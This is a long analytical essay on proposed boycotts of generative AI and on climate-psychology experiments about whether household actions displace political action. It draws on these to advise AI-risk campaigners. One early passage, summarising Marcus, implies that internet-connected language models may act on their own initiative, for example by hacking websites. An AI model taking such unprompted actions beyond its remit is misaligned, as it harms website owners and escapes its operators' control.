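In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) starts from AI developers' own statements. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had just written that AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade and that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist had made a similar admission a few days earlier. Marcus concludes that the leading developers are knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible to which the public never consented,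 and that they have no serious plan for making it safe.

Marcus next argues that the government won't step in. Marcus was optimistic after testifying to the US Senate in 2023, but the Senate has voted on nothing substantial since. Marcus also complains that the White House has an opaque policy and allowed GPT-6 Astra, which Marcus considers harder to monitor, without commenting publicly. Marcus would still prefer legislation and describes a boycott as a last resort.

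Marcus does not expect AI to cause extinction, because humans are too spread out and resilient for machines to wipe them all out. The real danger, on this view, is catastrophe: a pathogen designed with AI, a war started by AI-written disinformation, or an attack on critical infrastructure. The cause would be unreliability rather than excessive intelligence. Large language models choose their words by probability, so they are often right and sometimes wildly wrong, and companies have connected them to the internet anyway. Marcus contrasts them with older, deterministic software such as route planners, which always give the same output for the same input and have never hacked a website on their own initiative.

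The contrast with route planners is true but doesn't show that randomness is the problem. Engineers can remove most of a language model's randomness by setting it to pick the most likely word every time, but it will still make things up. A route planner is safe mainly because it can only plan routes. This objection doesn't defeat the argument for the boycott, which needs only the premise that nobody can yet make these models trustworthy, and the developers' own staff admit that.

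The boycott would end when the developers "get their house in order". Marcus wants a pause in building, or at least deploying, systems that people can't trust. He does not want a permanent ban on AI or even on superintelligence. Someone who fears superintelligence itself might find this position too weak, because a system that reliably follows instructions is still dangerous if a dictator gives the instructions.

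Marcus expects critics to ask about China, since a pause in the United States achieves little if Chinese developers carry on, and replies that the two countries should make a deal. Marcus also quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who says that anyone who builds something dangerous because China will build it anyway had better be really sure that China will.

Thompson makes a good point against the companies' excuse, but the call for a deal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Only governments can make a treaty, and Marcus proposes a boycott because the American government has failed to act. The plan is consistent if the boycott is meant to frighten politicians as well as companies, but then it needs a demand addressed to politicians, which it so far lacks.

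Nobody appears to have published a count of the people who joined Marcus's boycott, or app data showing any sign of it. OpenAI announced its 1.2 billion users less than three weeks after the essay came out. Its revenue stalled that autumn, but the company had cut its prices and was facing stronger competition, so the stall is not evidence of a boycott.

Even a large boycott would have a limited effect on an AI company's spending. If a tenth of OpenAI's paying consumers, about five million people, cancelled their subscriptions, the company would lose under $2.5 billion a year, or about 3 per cent of what it spends. Consumers supply less than half of its $50 billion annual revenue, so a larger effect would require business customers to join. The people who most like the idea of a boycott may be those who never use chatbots and so have no subscription to cancel.

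### When boycotts work

Most boycotts fail, according to Scott Galloway, a marketing professor who studied their history and ran a campaign in early 2026 to get people to cancel subscriptions to big technology companies. He considers one-day strikes "more cinematic than they are effective" (Fortune, 2026). The exceptions he names include the campaign against apartheid South Africa and the wave of Disney subscription cancellations in 2025, after the company took Jimmy Kimmel's talk show off the air. Disney put the show back on within a week.

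The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies that national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005, and found that about a quarter won some concession. Press attention influenced companies more than the number of customers who stopped buying, and companies whose sales or reputation had already declined were more likely to concede. Boycotts seldom hurt revenue much, so managers who concede are usually protecting the company's reputation. King's sample excludes boycotts that the newspapers didn't cover, which presumably succeeded less often.

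OpenAI's retreat over surveillance fits that pattern well. It came within days, before cancellations could have affected the company's finances. Newspapers around the world were running the story, and OpenAI was already losing ground to rivals. If reputation matters most, the 4.5 million people who shared posts may have mattered more than the 200,000 who cancelled, and the inflated totals helped the boycott because journalists repeated them.

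However, online calls for a boycott are a poor guide to what people buy. In 2020 the head of Goya, an American food company, praised President Trump, and many people on social media called for a boycott. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu studied purchases and found that Goya's sales rose by 22 per cent because Trump's supporters bought more, but the effect had disappeared three weeks later. App deletions over one weekend may have faded just as quickly.

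Bregman argues that successful boycotts have a single target and a product that people can easily replace. He cites the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, the boycott of Nestlé that began in 1977 and the 2023 boycott of Bud Light. Calls to leave Facebook failed because leaving meant losing photos and friends, whereas cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds and other chatbots are about as good.

The examples support "narrow" better than "easy". Black residents of Montgomery walked or shared cars for 381 days, which was hard, and the boycott ended when the Supreme Court ruled against segregated buses. Bregman's account leaves out the lawsuit that led to this ruling, and it is hard to know what the boycott would have achieved without it. Bud Light is the clearest case of damage to sales, which were more than a quarter below normal in the first three months. Drinkers could easily switch to another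 beer and could see which beer their friends were drinking. But those boycotters were angry about a promotion with a transgender influencer and had not agreed on what they wanted the company to do.

The Nestlé boycott is the most useful precedent. Campaigners objected to how the company marketed baby formula in poor countries, where mothers often had to mix it with dirty water. In 1981 the World Health Organization adopted a code on marketing such products, which gave the boycott a written standard. Campaigners suspended the boycott in 1984, when Nestlé agreed to follow the code, and resumed it in 1988 because they thought the company was violating the code. The boycott took seven years to get its first result, and it ran alongside an effort to change the rules for the whole industry.

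Alberto borrows a threshold from a 2018 experiment on social conventions by Damon Centola and colleagues. Groups of about 20 people settled on a convention, and then some participants, secretly working for the researchers, pushed for another. The groups switched once these dissenters made up a quarter of the members. A quarter of ChatGPT's users in March would have been 225 million people. Alberto recognises that the comparison is loose. The participants had to match one another's choices, while a person can use Claude even if everyone else uses ChatGPT. A boycott can also change a company's decisions without making the whole market switch.

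### A demand that a company can meet

The two AI campaigns differ on almost everything that seems to matter.

| | QuitGPT | Marcus's boycott |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One company | Generative AI |
| Demand | No donations to Trump or to the industry's super PACs; no mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons | A pause on AI that people can't trust |
| Substitutes | Other chatbots | Older software, or doing without |
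| End condition | OpenAI meets the demands and someone verifies it | Developers "get their house in order" |
| Known result | A partial change to one contract, with other causes | None so far |

QuitGPT has the better design because OpenAI's executives could stop donating immediately, and election filings would show whether they had. In February the organisers promised to end the boycott once the executives stopped donating to Trump, the Republicans and the super PAC. But by May they had added demands about surveillance and weapons, which are much harder to check because the contracts are secret. Adding demands gives a company less reason to meet the first ones.

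Marcus's target is far less clear. The essay's title refers to the whole technology, while Newport describes a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) notes that nobody could completely boycott the whole technology. The condition for ending the boycott is also vague. No single company can reform the whole industry, and Marcus doesn't say what test a developer would have to pass, so a firm that greatly improved its safety couldn't know whether its customers would return.

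A boycott over AI risk could copy QuitGPT's design, but substitutes would limit its effect. People join more readily when they can switch to an equally good product, which for a chatbot usually comes from another frontier developer, so a boycott that is easy to join can't do much to shrink the industry. It could press one company to make one change, such as letting outside testers examine each new model before release, and the threat of being boycotted next might then lead other companies to do the same. Such a boycott would be a form of political action that uses lost fees to get attention.

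Persuading a large customer to leave may put more pressure on an AI company than cancelling individual subscriptions. According to QuitGPT's organisers, one supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth over a million dollars a year, as much as 4,000 ordinary subscribers pay. If the university agreed, OpenAI would lose about $2,000 a year per signature, eight times what it loses when one subscriber cancels. People who had never paid for ChatGPT could also sign.

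## Whether household actions help or displace political action

Giving up a chatbot has very little effect on an AI company, but it might lead the person who gives it up to write to a senator, or to feel that they have done their share. Nobody appears to have tested which happens with AI. Climate researchers have run many such tests, usually by having people do a household action, or think about one, and then measuring their support for climate policy.

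Psychologists have reasons to expect either result. The *consistency* prediction is that household action encourages political action, because people like their actions and beliefs to fit together and partly work out what they believe from what they do. A man who starts cycling to work may come to see himself as someone who cares about the climate, and then sign a petition because such a person would. Practice may also help. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* points out that people who have already made a change think it more feasible, so they are more willing to support policies in the same area.

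*Licensing* is the opposite prediction, that a good deed makes people feel entitled to skip the next one. Castro Santa, Drews and van den Bergh (2024), in *Behavioral spillovers from green purchases*, describe it as a moral bank account in which good deeds are deposits that people later draw on. For example, someone who cycles instead of driving may feel he has done enough and not sign a petition.

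Whether a household action encourages or displaces political action may depend on why the person took it. Sparkman and colleagues expected consistency when people act on their values or identity. Licensing is more likely when people act to relieve guilt or fear, because the motive disappears along with the feeling.

### Experiments that found displacement

The best-known evidence for displacement comes from Japan. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the country shut down most of its reactors, and a grassroots movement called *setsuden* ("power saving") encouraged people to use less air conditioning and unplug their appliances. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed 12,000 people. Half read about setsuden and ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken. The others read only the description or nothing at all.

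Everyone then said whether they would support a higher tax on carbon emissions. People who had filled in the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. They were also more likely to say that individual actions mattered more than the government's. But Werfel varied only whether people had just listed their efforts, not how much energy they had saved, so the experiment measures the effect of remembering household actions rather than doing them.

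In further surveys, Werfel asked about a single easy action, such as recycling one item in the past week. Support for the tax fell again, but by too little to rule out chance. Among people who thought recycling was important, support fell by 15 per cent.

In a 2019 study, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less likely to choose a carbon tax when they were also offered a policy to promote renewable electricity. They asked 201 Americans to imagine that they were policymakers. Half could either introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton or do nothing, and 70 per cent chose the tax. The other half could also choose a rule that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Although they could choose both policies, only 55 per cent chose the tax, with or without the rule. The study did not ask participants about their behaviour at home.

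The researchers checked whether people were simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. In an experiment with about 800 people that stressed the tax's cost to consumers, offering the green default cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 per cent. Offering a similar default for pension saving left support at 44 per cent. Even among graduates of a public policy school, support for the carbon tax was about 17 percentage points lower if they considered the green default first.

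A little information removed the effect. In the last experiment, 70 per cent backed the tax when they considered it first and 60 per cent when they considered the default first. Support for the tax rose to 72 per cent when the researchers also explained that the default would barely reduce total emissions, and to 73 per cent when they explained that the tax revenue could pay for cuts to other taxes. Neither explanation changed support for the default much. People seem to have treated the default as a cheap way to avoid an expensive tax until they learned how little it would achieve.

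A green default is a government policy, so this isn't quite a test of household actions. Goldwert and colleagues ran an experiment closer to what an environmental campaign does. One group of Americans saw how 21 household actions rank by the emissions they save. Another group guessed each action's rank before seeing the answer, and a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. All three groups rated their commitment to household and collective actions before and after.

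Commitment to the collective actions fell by 2.09 points out of 100 among those who saw the ranking, by 2.65 among those who guessed first, and by 0.88 among the Dickens readers. The lessons therefore account for a drop of 1.2 to 1.8 points. The researchers had not told participants how well collective action works, and they suggest that telling them might have reduced or even reversed the drop.

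The paper also reports that the lessons made people see collective action as less effective, but its evidence for this is doubtful. According to the methods section, participants rated effectiveness only once, at the end, so there was no earlier rating to compare with. The changes the paper gives for perceived effectiveness are also almost identical to those for commitment.

Castro Santa and colleagues tested whether green shopping affects support for climate policy. They gave 1,985 Americans $25 each to spend in an online shop, and ten people drawn by lottery received vouchers for what they had chosen. Some participants used a shop that sold mostly organic, natural or recycled products, while others used a conventional one. Among the 803 people who then answered questions about climate policy, support was 0.37 points lower on a seven-point scale for those who used the standard green shop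 than for those who used the conventional shop. When the green products were cheaper than the ordinary ones, the difference was 0.51 points.

The researchers looked for signs of licensing and found none. Green shoppers didn't come to see themselves as greener, or as having done enough, any more than the others did. But the researchers measured people's usual view of themselves two months later, when about 40 per cent had dropped out, so they could have missed a small change. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports displacement in agriculture as well, after respondents thought about low-cost ways to cut emissions.

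### Who pays, and why people act

Sparkman and colleagues suspected that a checklist like Werfel's lowers support only when a tax seems to fall on individuals and people haven't connected their actions to their values. They studied 3,182 people in the eastern and midwestern United States. Some ticked which of 13 energy-saving actions they took, others did this and also wrote about how those actions related to their values, and a control group did neither. The researchers then asked everyone about a state carbon tax of $50 a tonne. Half read that it would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, and half read that polluting industries, such as cement, would pay.

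Ticking the list lowered support for the tax by 0.16 standard deviations when individuals would pay. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and by convention a difference of 0.2 is small. People who had ticked the list were more likely to call the tax unfair because they already did many things to save resources. The list made no clear difference to support when industry would pay, or when people had also written about their values.

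When people were told that industry would pay, support rose by 0.98 standard deviations, about six times the drop caused by the checklist. Anyone trying to pass a carbon tax should therefore worry much more about who appears to pay than about whether voters have been recycling.

In the first experiment, about a third of the people who wrote about their values mentioned money, which is a reason to oppose a tax. In a second experiment, with 1,599 people, the researchers asked about motives other than saving money, and about identity and how people in society should behave. Support for the tax on individuals was 57 per cent among people asked these questions, compared with 50 per cent in the control group. Among people who only ticked the checklist, it was 45 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Across both experiments, the checklist lowered support by an average of 0.12 standard deviations.

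Licensing and consistency may work on the same person at once. Karine Lacroix and colleagues surveyed three groups of 1,037, 2,461 and 2,437 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Reminding people of their household actions strengthened both their feeling that they had done enough and their identity as environmentalists, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations. The reminders didn't reduce their willingness to take collective action. Support rose for a carbon tax paid by companies and stayed the same for one paid by individuals.

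People can also see household actions as a substitute for policy and still support policy. Omid Ghasemi, a climate psychologist at the University of New South Wales, compared responses in Iran and Australia. Medianet (2025) reports that the Australian public, on average, saw personal actions as moderate substitutes for systemic change, but strongly supported systemic change whether or not they held that view. Australian students tended to support systemic change more after seeing a larger number of individual actions.

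### Postcards and petitions

The experiments described so far asked people what they thought or intended. Two others gave them something political to do.

Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, recruited members of hobby clubs, sports teams and civic groups in Massachusetts. Of the 125 people in the final analysis, 86 had chosen a new habit, such as unplugging appliances or taking their own bags to the shop, and kept it up for three weeks. The other 39 heard about such habits but weren't asked to adopt one. Everyone then received a postcard asking a senator to vote for policies to slow climate change, which they could sign and send back for delivery. Among those with a new habit, 29 per cent returned the postcard, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

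This is the most encouraging result for the hope that household actions lead to political action, but it depends on very few people, roughly 25 postcards against five. Lacasse also found no clear direct effect on other habits, plans for home improvements or support for climate policies. Because there were so many comparisons, Lacasse counted a difference only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The figure for the postcards was 1.6 per cent, so that result would have failed the same test.

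Lacasse also excluded nine people who performed their new habit less than half the time. That probably made the remaining group more conscientious than the control group, and conscientious people may be more likely to return postcards.

A much larger experiment found no effect on political action. Köbrich León, Picard and Schobin (2024), in *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*, invited 10,670 Germans to sort up to 30 photographs of food by whether they showed meat, fish and so on, to help train an app that estimates a meal's carbon footprint. About 70 per cent volunteered, for no extra pay. Participants could then add their names and addresses to a real petition to the German parliament. For most participants, the petition asked for a car tax that depended more on emissions.

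In the largest part of the experiment, with 5,492 people, sorting photographs lowered the chance of signing by an estimated one percentage point, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of seven points to a rise of five. The result didn't change when the task was easier or when the petition was about loneliness instead of a car tax. Sorting photographs is not a typical household action, but it resembles rinsing out a jar for recycling in that people did it alone, in a few minutes and to help the climate.

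### Are boycotters more political?

Boycotters seem to be more politically active than other people. Lacasse cites two 2012 studies that found that people who consistently boycotted environmentally harmful products, or bought green ones, also participated more in conventional politics and activism. If boycotting made them more active, a boycott of ChatGPT might be worth running even if OpenAI never noticed it.

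But these studies don't show that household actions lead to political action. Someone who cares about the environment, has free evenings and has friends in politics is likely to do both. Political action can also lead to household action, since activists hear about boycotts at meetings. For example, democracy activists started QuitGPT, so a survey of its supporters would probably find many people who vote and march, but most of them might have done so without the boycott.

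The German experiment shows how misleading such a correlation can be. People who sorted photographs were 3.2 percentage points more likely to sign the petition than those who didn't, but they had chosen to sort them. To separate cause from choice, the researchers randomly gave some people a page that made it easy to accept the task and others a page that made it harder. The easy page raised participation by 39 points. Since the layout of a page shouldn't affect anyone's views on car tax, any difference in signing between the two groups should come from the extra participation:

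effect of taking part = difference in signing ÷ difference in participation.

The published estimates imply that signing was about 0.4 points lower among people who saw the easy page. Dividing −0.4 by 0.39 gives about −1, the one-point drop reported above. The positive correlation came from the kind of people who volunteered.

*Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?* tracks the same people over time, using annual surveys of 2,778 Australians from 2021 to 2024. Those who did more at home also signed more petitions, went to more demonstrations and supported climate policies more strongly, according to Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026). But when a person's household actions increased in one year, their political engagement was no higher or lower the next, and there was no sign of an effect building up over several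 years.

Ghasemi, the lead author, says in UNSW's *Recycling isn't a distraction but it won't stop climate change either* (2026) that individual actions "neither facilitate nor undermine broader climate engagement". Both kinds of action seem to come from values people already hold. The surveys would miss an effect that faded within a few weeks, and the study didn't randomly assign household actions, but the result agrees well with the German experiment.

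### Easy at home, effective in politics

People are bad at judging how much household actions achieve, which may help a small action feel like enough. The Americans in the Goldwert experiment greatly overrated efficient appliances and recycling, which ranked last and second to last of the 21 actions. They underrated skipping a transatlantic flight and not getting a dog, which ranked at the top. Conservatives and liberals made much the same mistakes, as did richer and poorer participants.

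Corrections had only a modest effect on what people were willing to do. Compared with the control group, commitment in the group that guessed first fell by 1.3 points for actions they had overrated and rose by 1.3 points for those they had underrated. One of the more popular changes was switching from beef to meats such as poultry. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability reports that participants thought this could be really easy.

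That fits the wider pattern in the experiment, in which ease mattered most for household actions and effectiveness mattered most for collective ones. Suppose one action scores 80 out of 100 for ease and 30 for effectiveness, and another scores the reverse. The estimates from Goldwert and colleagues imply that people would commit about 25 points more to the easy one if both were household actions, and about 10 points more to the effective one if both were collective. One possible reason is that an easy household action takes little effort and sometimes saves money, so people may find it worth doing even if it achieves nothing else. They have less reason to give up a Saturday for a march if they don't expect it to work.

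A council that wants people to recycle might therefore do better to collect the bins more often than to explain how much recycling saves. The researchers note that people who think government is gridlocked may see little value in politics. For them, the alternative to a household action is doing nothing, so the household action doesn't displace political action.

### Small effects, mostly in what people say

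| Experiment | What came first | Outcome | Difference | Stated or actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werfel | Listing past energy savings | Support for a carbon tax | About 13% less likely | Stated |
| Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein | The offer of a green default | Choosing a carbon tax | 70% down to 55% | Stated |
| Goldwert and colleagues | A lesson on household actions | Commitment to collective action | 1.2 to 1.8 points lower out of 100 | Stated |
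| Castro Santa and colleagues | Buying from a green shop | Support for climate policy | 0.37 lower on a 7-point scale | Stated |
| Sparkman and colleagues | Listing energy savings | Support for a tax on individuals | 0.12 standard deviations lower | Stated |
| Sparkman and colleagues | Listing them and reflecting on values | Support for a tax on individuals | 50% up to 57% | Stated |
| Lacroix and colleagues | A reminder of past actions | Willingness to act collectively | No drop | Stated |
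| Lacasse | Three weeks of a new habit | Sending a postcard to a senator | 13% up to 29% | Actual |
| Köbrich León and colleagues | Sorting food photographs | Signing a petition | No clear change | Actual |

The table shows clear drops only in survey answers. Neither experiment that counted political acts found displacement, though the German result is also consistent with a drop of a few points.

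A 2019 meta-analysis combined 22 experiments and similar studies in which one environmental action came before another. As Castro Santa and colleagues summarise it, the first action tended to raise people's intention to take the second but was more likely to reduce what they actually did. Both effects were small, especially the one on behaviour. The studies covered environmental behaviour in general, so the second action could be saving electricity instead of contacting a politician. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that people who give something up and then say they will write to a senator will do so.

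Hagmann and colleagues found the largest displacement, a loss of 15 points, which would be enough to defeat most ballot measures. The average across their climate experiments, 0.30 standard deviations, is more than twice the effect of Sparkman's checklist. However, this displacement came from offering people a rival policy. Experiments in which people only did or remembered something mostly produced smaller changes. A drop of 1.8 points in commitment, for example, is like someone moving from 60 to just over 58 on a 100-point scale.

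Little evidence shows that the effects last. Most of the experiments measured opinions within minutes. When Goldwert and colleagues questioned 3,131 of their participants again a week later, they still had a better idea of which actions save the most, but the overall shift in commitments towards those actions had disappeared. The paper's main text doesn't report whether the drop in collective commitments lasted any longer. Lacasse describes a campaign that persuaded residents to save water but led them to use more electricity. That difference also disappeared once the campaign stopped sending them feedback on their water use.

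### What this implies for AI

None of these experiments involved AI, so any prediction about household actions against AI risk is an inference from climate research. Campaigners might, for example, ask people to give up chatbots, which would have a tiny effect, while also asking for laws whose costs would fall on AI companies.

The evidence on who pays suggests that giving up chatbots wouldn't reduce support for those laws. Compulsory safety testing or a ban on superintelligence would cost developers money, much as the tax on industry would cost cement makers, and people's support for that tax didn't clearly change after they listed their own efforts. Support might even rise slightly, as it did for Lacroix's tax on companies. This prediction would be less reliable if the companies persuaded the public that regulation meant paying more for a worse chatbot. People who had already cut down or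 were paying for an offset might then complain about having to contribute twice.

Motives would also matter. A person who refuses AI on principle has already connected the refusal to their values, and Sparkman and colleagues found that support for policy rose when people made that connection. Someone who cancels a subscription because an article frightened them may just feel better and stop there. The many people who don't use chatbots because they aren't interested in them have made no sacrifice, so neither consistency nor licensing should affect their politics much.

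The main danger would be exaggeration. If campaigners implied that cancelling ChatGPT could stop a catastrophe, people might treat it as an easy substitute for political action, as Hagmann's participants treated the green default. Being honest about the small effect would probably lose the campaign few followers. Support for the default was 82 per cent without the information about its small effect and 79 per cent with it, a difference that could be chance, and commitment to household actions depends only weakly on how effective people think they are. Campaigners could admit that one subscription is about five billionths of OpenAI's revenue and still keep most of the people who would find it easy to cancel. They would have more trouble with people who use a chatbot every day, who would find it harder to cancel.

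Mild policies may be more likely than household actions to displace strong policies. The closest AI equivalent of the green default is something like a warning label, or a rule requiring users' consent before their conversations are used for training, rather than giving up a chatbot. People who could choose both such a rule and a ban on superintelligence might choose only the rule, although it would do almost nothing about AI risk.

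AI campaigners also need people to act, not just approve of a law in a survey. The German petition suggests that a small personal action would leave the number of emails to senators about the same. Campaigners therefore have little reason to avoid suggesting a household action for fear of displacing political action, or to invent one in the hope of turning people into activists. Lacroix's team found that messages directly encouraging collective action may work better than reminders of what people have done at home. Campaigners who want people to write to a senator would probably do better to ask them to do so than to praise them for giving up ChatGPT.

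## Whether concern about AI turns into resignation or politics

People who fear AI and can do nothing about it at home might stop thinking about it, because a danger is unpleasant to dwell on when nothing seems to help. Or they might turn to politics, since they have no other outlet. Campaigners should find them a household action soon, even a weak one, if people are giving up, but may be better off without one if people are turning to politics.

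| | If people resign themselves | If people turn to politics |
|---|---|---|
| Worried people with nothing to do at home | Avoid the subject | Write, vote and protest more than they otherwise would |
| Offering them a household action | Makes them readier to engage | Takes some of their effort away from politics |
| Frightening them further | Makes them avoid the subject more | Makes them more active |

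Another possibility is that many people who tell pollsters they worry about AI worry much more about everyday matters such as rent. They would do little about AI even though they weren't avoiding the subject, and an outsider would struggle to tell them from people who had given up.

### From fear to avoidance

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the *extended parallel process model*, the best-known account of how fear leads to avoidance. For example, suppose a couple receive a leaflet warning that radon, a radioactive gas, may be seeping into their basement.

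1. They judge the threat. They ask themselves whether radon is dangerous and whether their own house is likely to have it. If either answer is no, they throw the leaflet away and think no more about it.
2. If both answers are yes, they become afraid, and the fear makes them judge the remedy. They ask whether a fan would clear the gas (response efficacy) and whether they could afford and install one (self-efficacy).
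3. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. They test the basement and buy the fan.
4. If they doubt either, they are still afraid but have nothing to do about it, so they try to control the fear instead. They avoid the subject, decide that the scientists are exaggerating, or get annoyed with whoever sent the leaflet.

The two parallel processes in the model's name are controlling the danger and controlling the fear. The model implies that campaigners who make a leaflet more frightening only make matters worse for people who don't believe in the remedy.

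The remedy can be a political action, such as emailing a senator, rather than a household one, provided that people believe the email would help and are able to send it. AI campaigners have made sending it very easy, so if people are resigned, they probably doubt that it would help. They may partly doubt that others will take part. Someone could believe that 100,000 emails would change a senator's mind but not send one because she expects hardly anyone else to.

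Many people may never get past the first step. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 Americans, in which 48.6 per cent thought AI very or extremely risky for society but only 24.1 per cent thought it that risky for themselves. So at least half of those who saw a great risk to society didn't see a great risk to themselves. According to the model, such people feel little fear and have nothing to avoid.

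A meta-analysis of 127 papers supports a mild version of the model. According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), the meta-analysis found that frightening messages generally worked, and worked better when they also explained how to respond. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the model, in which fear backfires unless the message states a remedy. But many of these messages concern health, and a smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows he could quit. People who hear that AI might end the world seldom know of a comparable step they could take.

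At least one audience was willing to think about existential risk from AI, which includes the risk of human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard talk on the subject. The audience's median estimate of the risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 per cent before the talk to 70 per cent after it. Afterwards, 96 per cent of those who responded agreed that the risk should be a global priority. However, people who choose to attend such a talk are unusually willing to think about extinction, and the survey measured their beliefs rather than what they did next.

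### Two climate experiments

Two large American experiments tested ways of getting people to act on climate change, including messages about efficacy. Each compared 17 short messages or exercises with a control group.

For *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,624 people who believed in climate change. After the exercise, participants said whether they intended to do more or less of seven household actions, such as eating vegan meals, and five collective ones, such as volunteering. They also rated how much good each action would do if many people took it.

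Learning how much each action reduces emissions made people think the actions were more effective, but didn't reliably make them intend to do more. Information about carbon footprints didn't reliably raise intentions either. In the exercise that raised intentions most, people imagined themselves living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. This made them angrier and more afraid, but didn't change how effective they thought the actions were.

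Fear worked and information about efficacy didn't, but this need not contradict the extended parallel process model, because the participants had a remedy. They imagined a preventable disaster and then saw a list of 12 things they could do. Most were household actions, which people choose more for ease than for effectiveness, so self-efficacy may have mattered more. The two exercises that most raised people's confidence that they could act also raised their intentions to act. In one, people wrote a letter for a child they knew to read in 2050, and in the other, they listed ways in which acting would benefit them personally.

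*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) focused on advocacy and had 31,324 participants. Each message took up to five minutes, and the control group watched a video about tying knots. Goldwert also led the experiment that taught people how household actions rank.

The most consistently effective message combined collective efficacy with the emotional benefits of taking part. It described how the Sunrise Movement, a climate campaign group, helped get climate policies into American law. It also told participants that acting could make them happier and connect them with other people, and asked them to write about such experiences. Compared with the control group, it raised public advocacy, such as sharing a video or committing to attend a march, by 10 points out of 100. It raised political advocacy, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative,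 by 6 points.

These scores average several measures, some of which are only promises, so a rise of ten points doesn't mean that ten more people in every hundred went on a march. In the control group, 65 per cent were likely to commit to attending a march, but only 19 per cent said they had signed a petition that the researchers had just shown them.

The researchers also delivered real letters to representatives. A patriotic message, which presented care for the environment as a defence of the American way of life, increased letter-writing the most. It raised the odds of writing by 27 per cent, which implies that about 47 per cent of those who saw it wrote a letter, compared with 41 per cent of the control group.

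The leading message seems to have worked mainly by strengthening people's belief in efficacy, though follow-up experiments found that neither half of the message worked as well alone. A message that paired frightening facts with solutions, much as the extended parallel process model recommends, did less well. Results varied by party, and most messages had little effect on Republicans. Two weeks later, the researchers detected no difference between any group and the control group, but only about a quarter of participants had come back, too few to rule out a lasting effect.

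Neither experiment tested the situation that the resignation hypothesis describes, in which people hear a frightening message and are given nothing to do. The megastudy is weak evidence against the idea that people turn to politics because they lack household actions. The collective message made people readier for political action, but it also produced the second-largest rise in commitments to fly less and eat less beef.

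It also made little difference whether a message praised household actions or criticised the attention they get. Goldwert and colleagues list one of each among the messages that consistently performed well. The first said that individual choices can lead to wider change. The second was a talk in which a scientist described how BP popularised the carbon footprint and urged people to organise instead.

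### Wanting a say in AI

Surveys in 2026 show clearly that Americans want more control over AI, but provide much less evidence about whether they think they could get it. Eom and colleagues call it essential to understand whether people feel they influence AI's development, yet their report gives no figure for this. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* found that a majority feel they have little or no control over whether their own lives involve AI. This is different from feeling powerless over how AI is developed, because someone who can't get rid of the AI summaries above her search results may still think that Congress could regulate the company that makes them.

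Research in Europe and the United States points to a broader feeling of helplessness. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents tended to see technological change as something that happened to them. Those on lower incomes were more worried about AI, and the researchers suggest that these respondents see AI as part of a system that already works against them.

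The demand for regulation is much better documented. In February and March 2026, 65 per cent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Even among those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 per cent agreed. By the summer the overall figure was 68 per cent, though the rise could be due to chance. In August, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

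In an October poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers.

But people can want regulation without being ready to work for it. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on the same day as a report of another poll, in which AI came last of 13 issues that voters cared about. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes that second poll, of 1,502 registered voters, in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, founded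 the new organisation that commissioned the poll. The organisation had no reason to want AI to come last, which makes that result more believable.

A person who thinks AI could end humanity and still ranks it last might be avoiding a terrifying subject. She might also think the danger is real but unlikely, or many years away, and be more worried about paying for this week's groceries. The polls don't show which explanation is right. Pollsters would need to ask worried people whether they avoid news about AI, and whether they think anything they could do would help.

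The October poll suggests one reason people might doubt that politics would help. Few Americans thought either main party was better at handling AI, though 67 per cent disapproved of how President Trump was handling it. Voters who strongly want regulation but see no difference between the parties on AI may not know whom to vote for.

### Why the extinction message came last

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages about AI might get Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people messages on six themes, three per theme. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the 18 messages at random and picked the most and least compelling.

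| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | Low |
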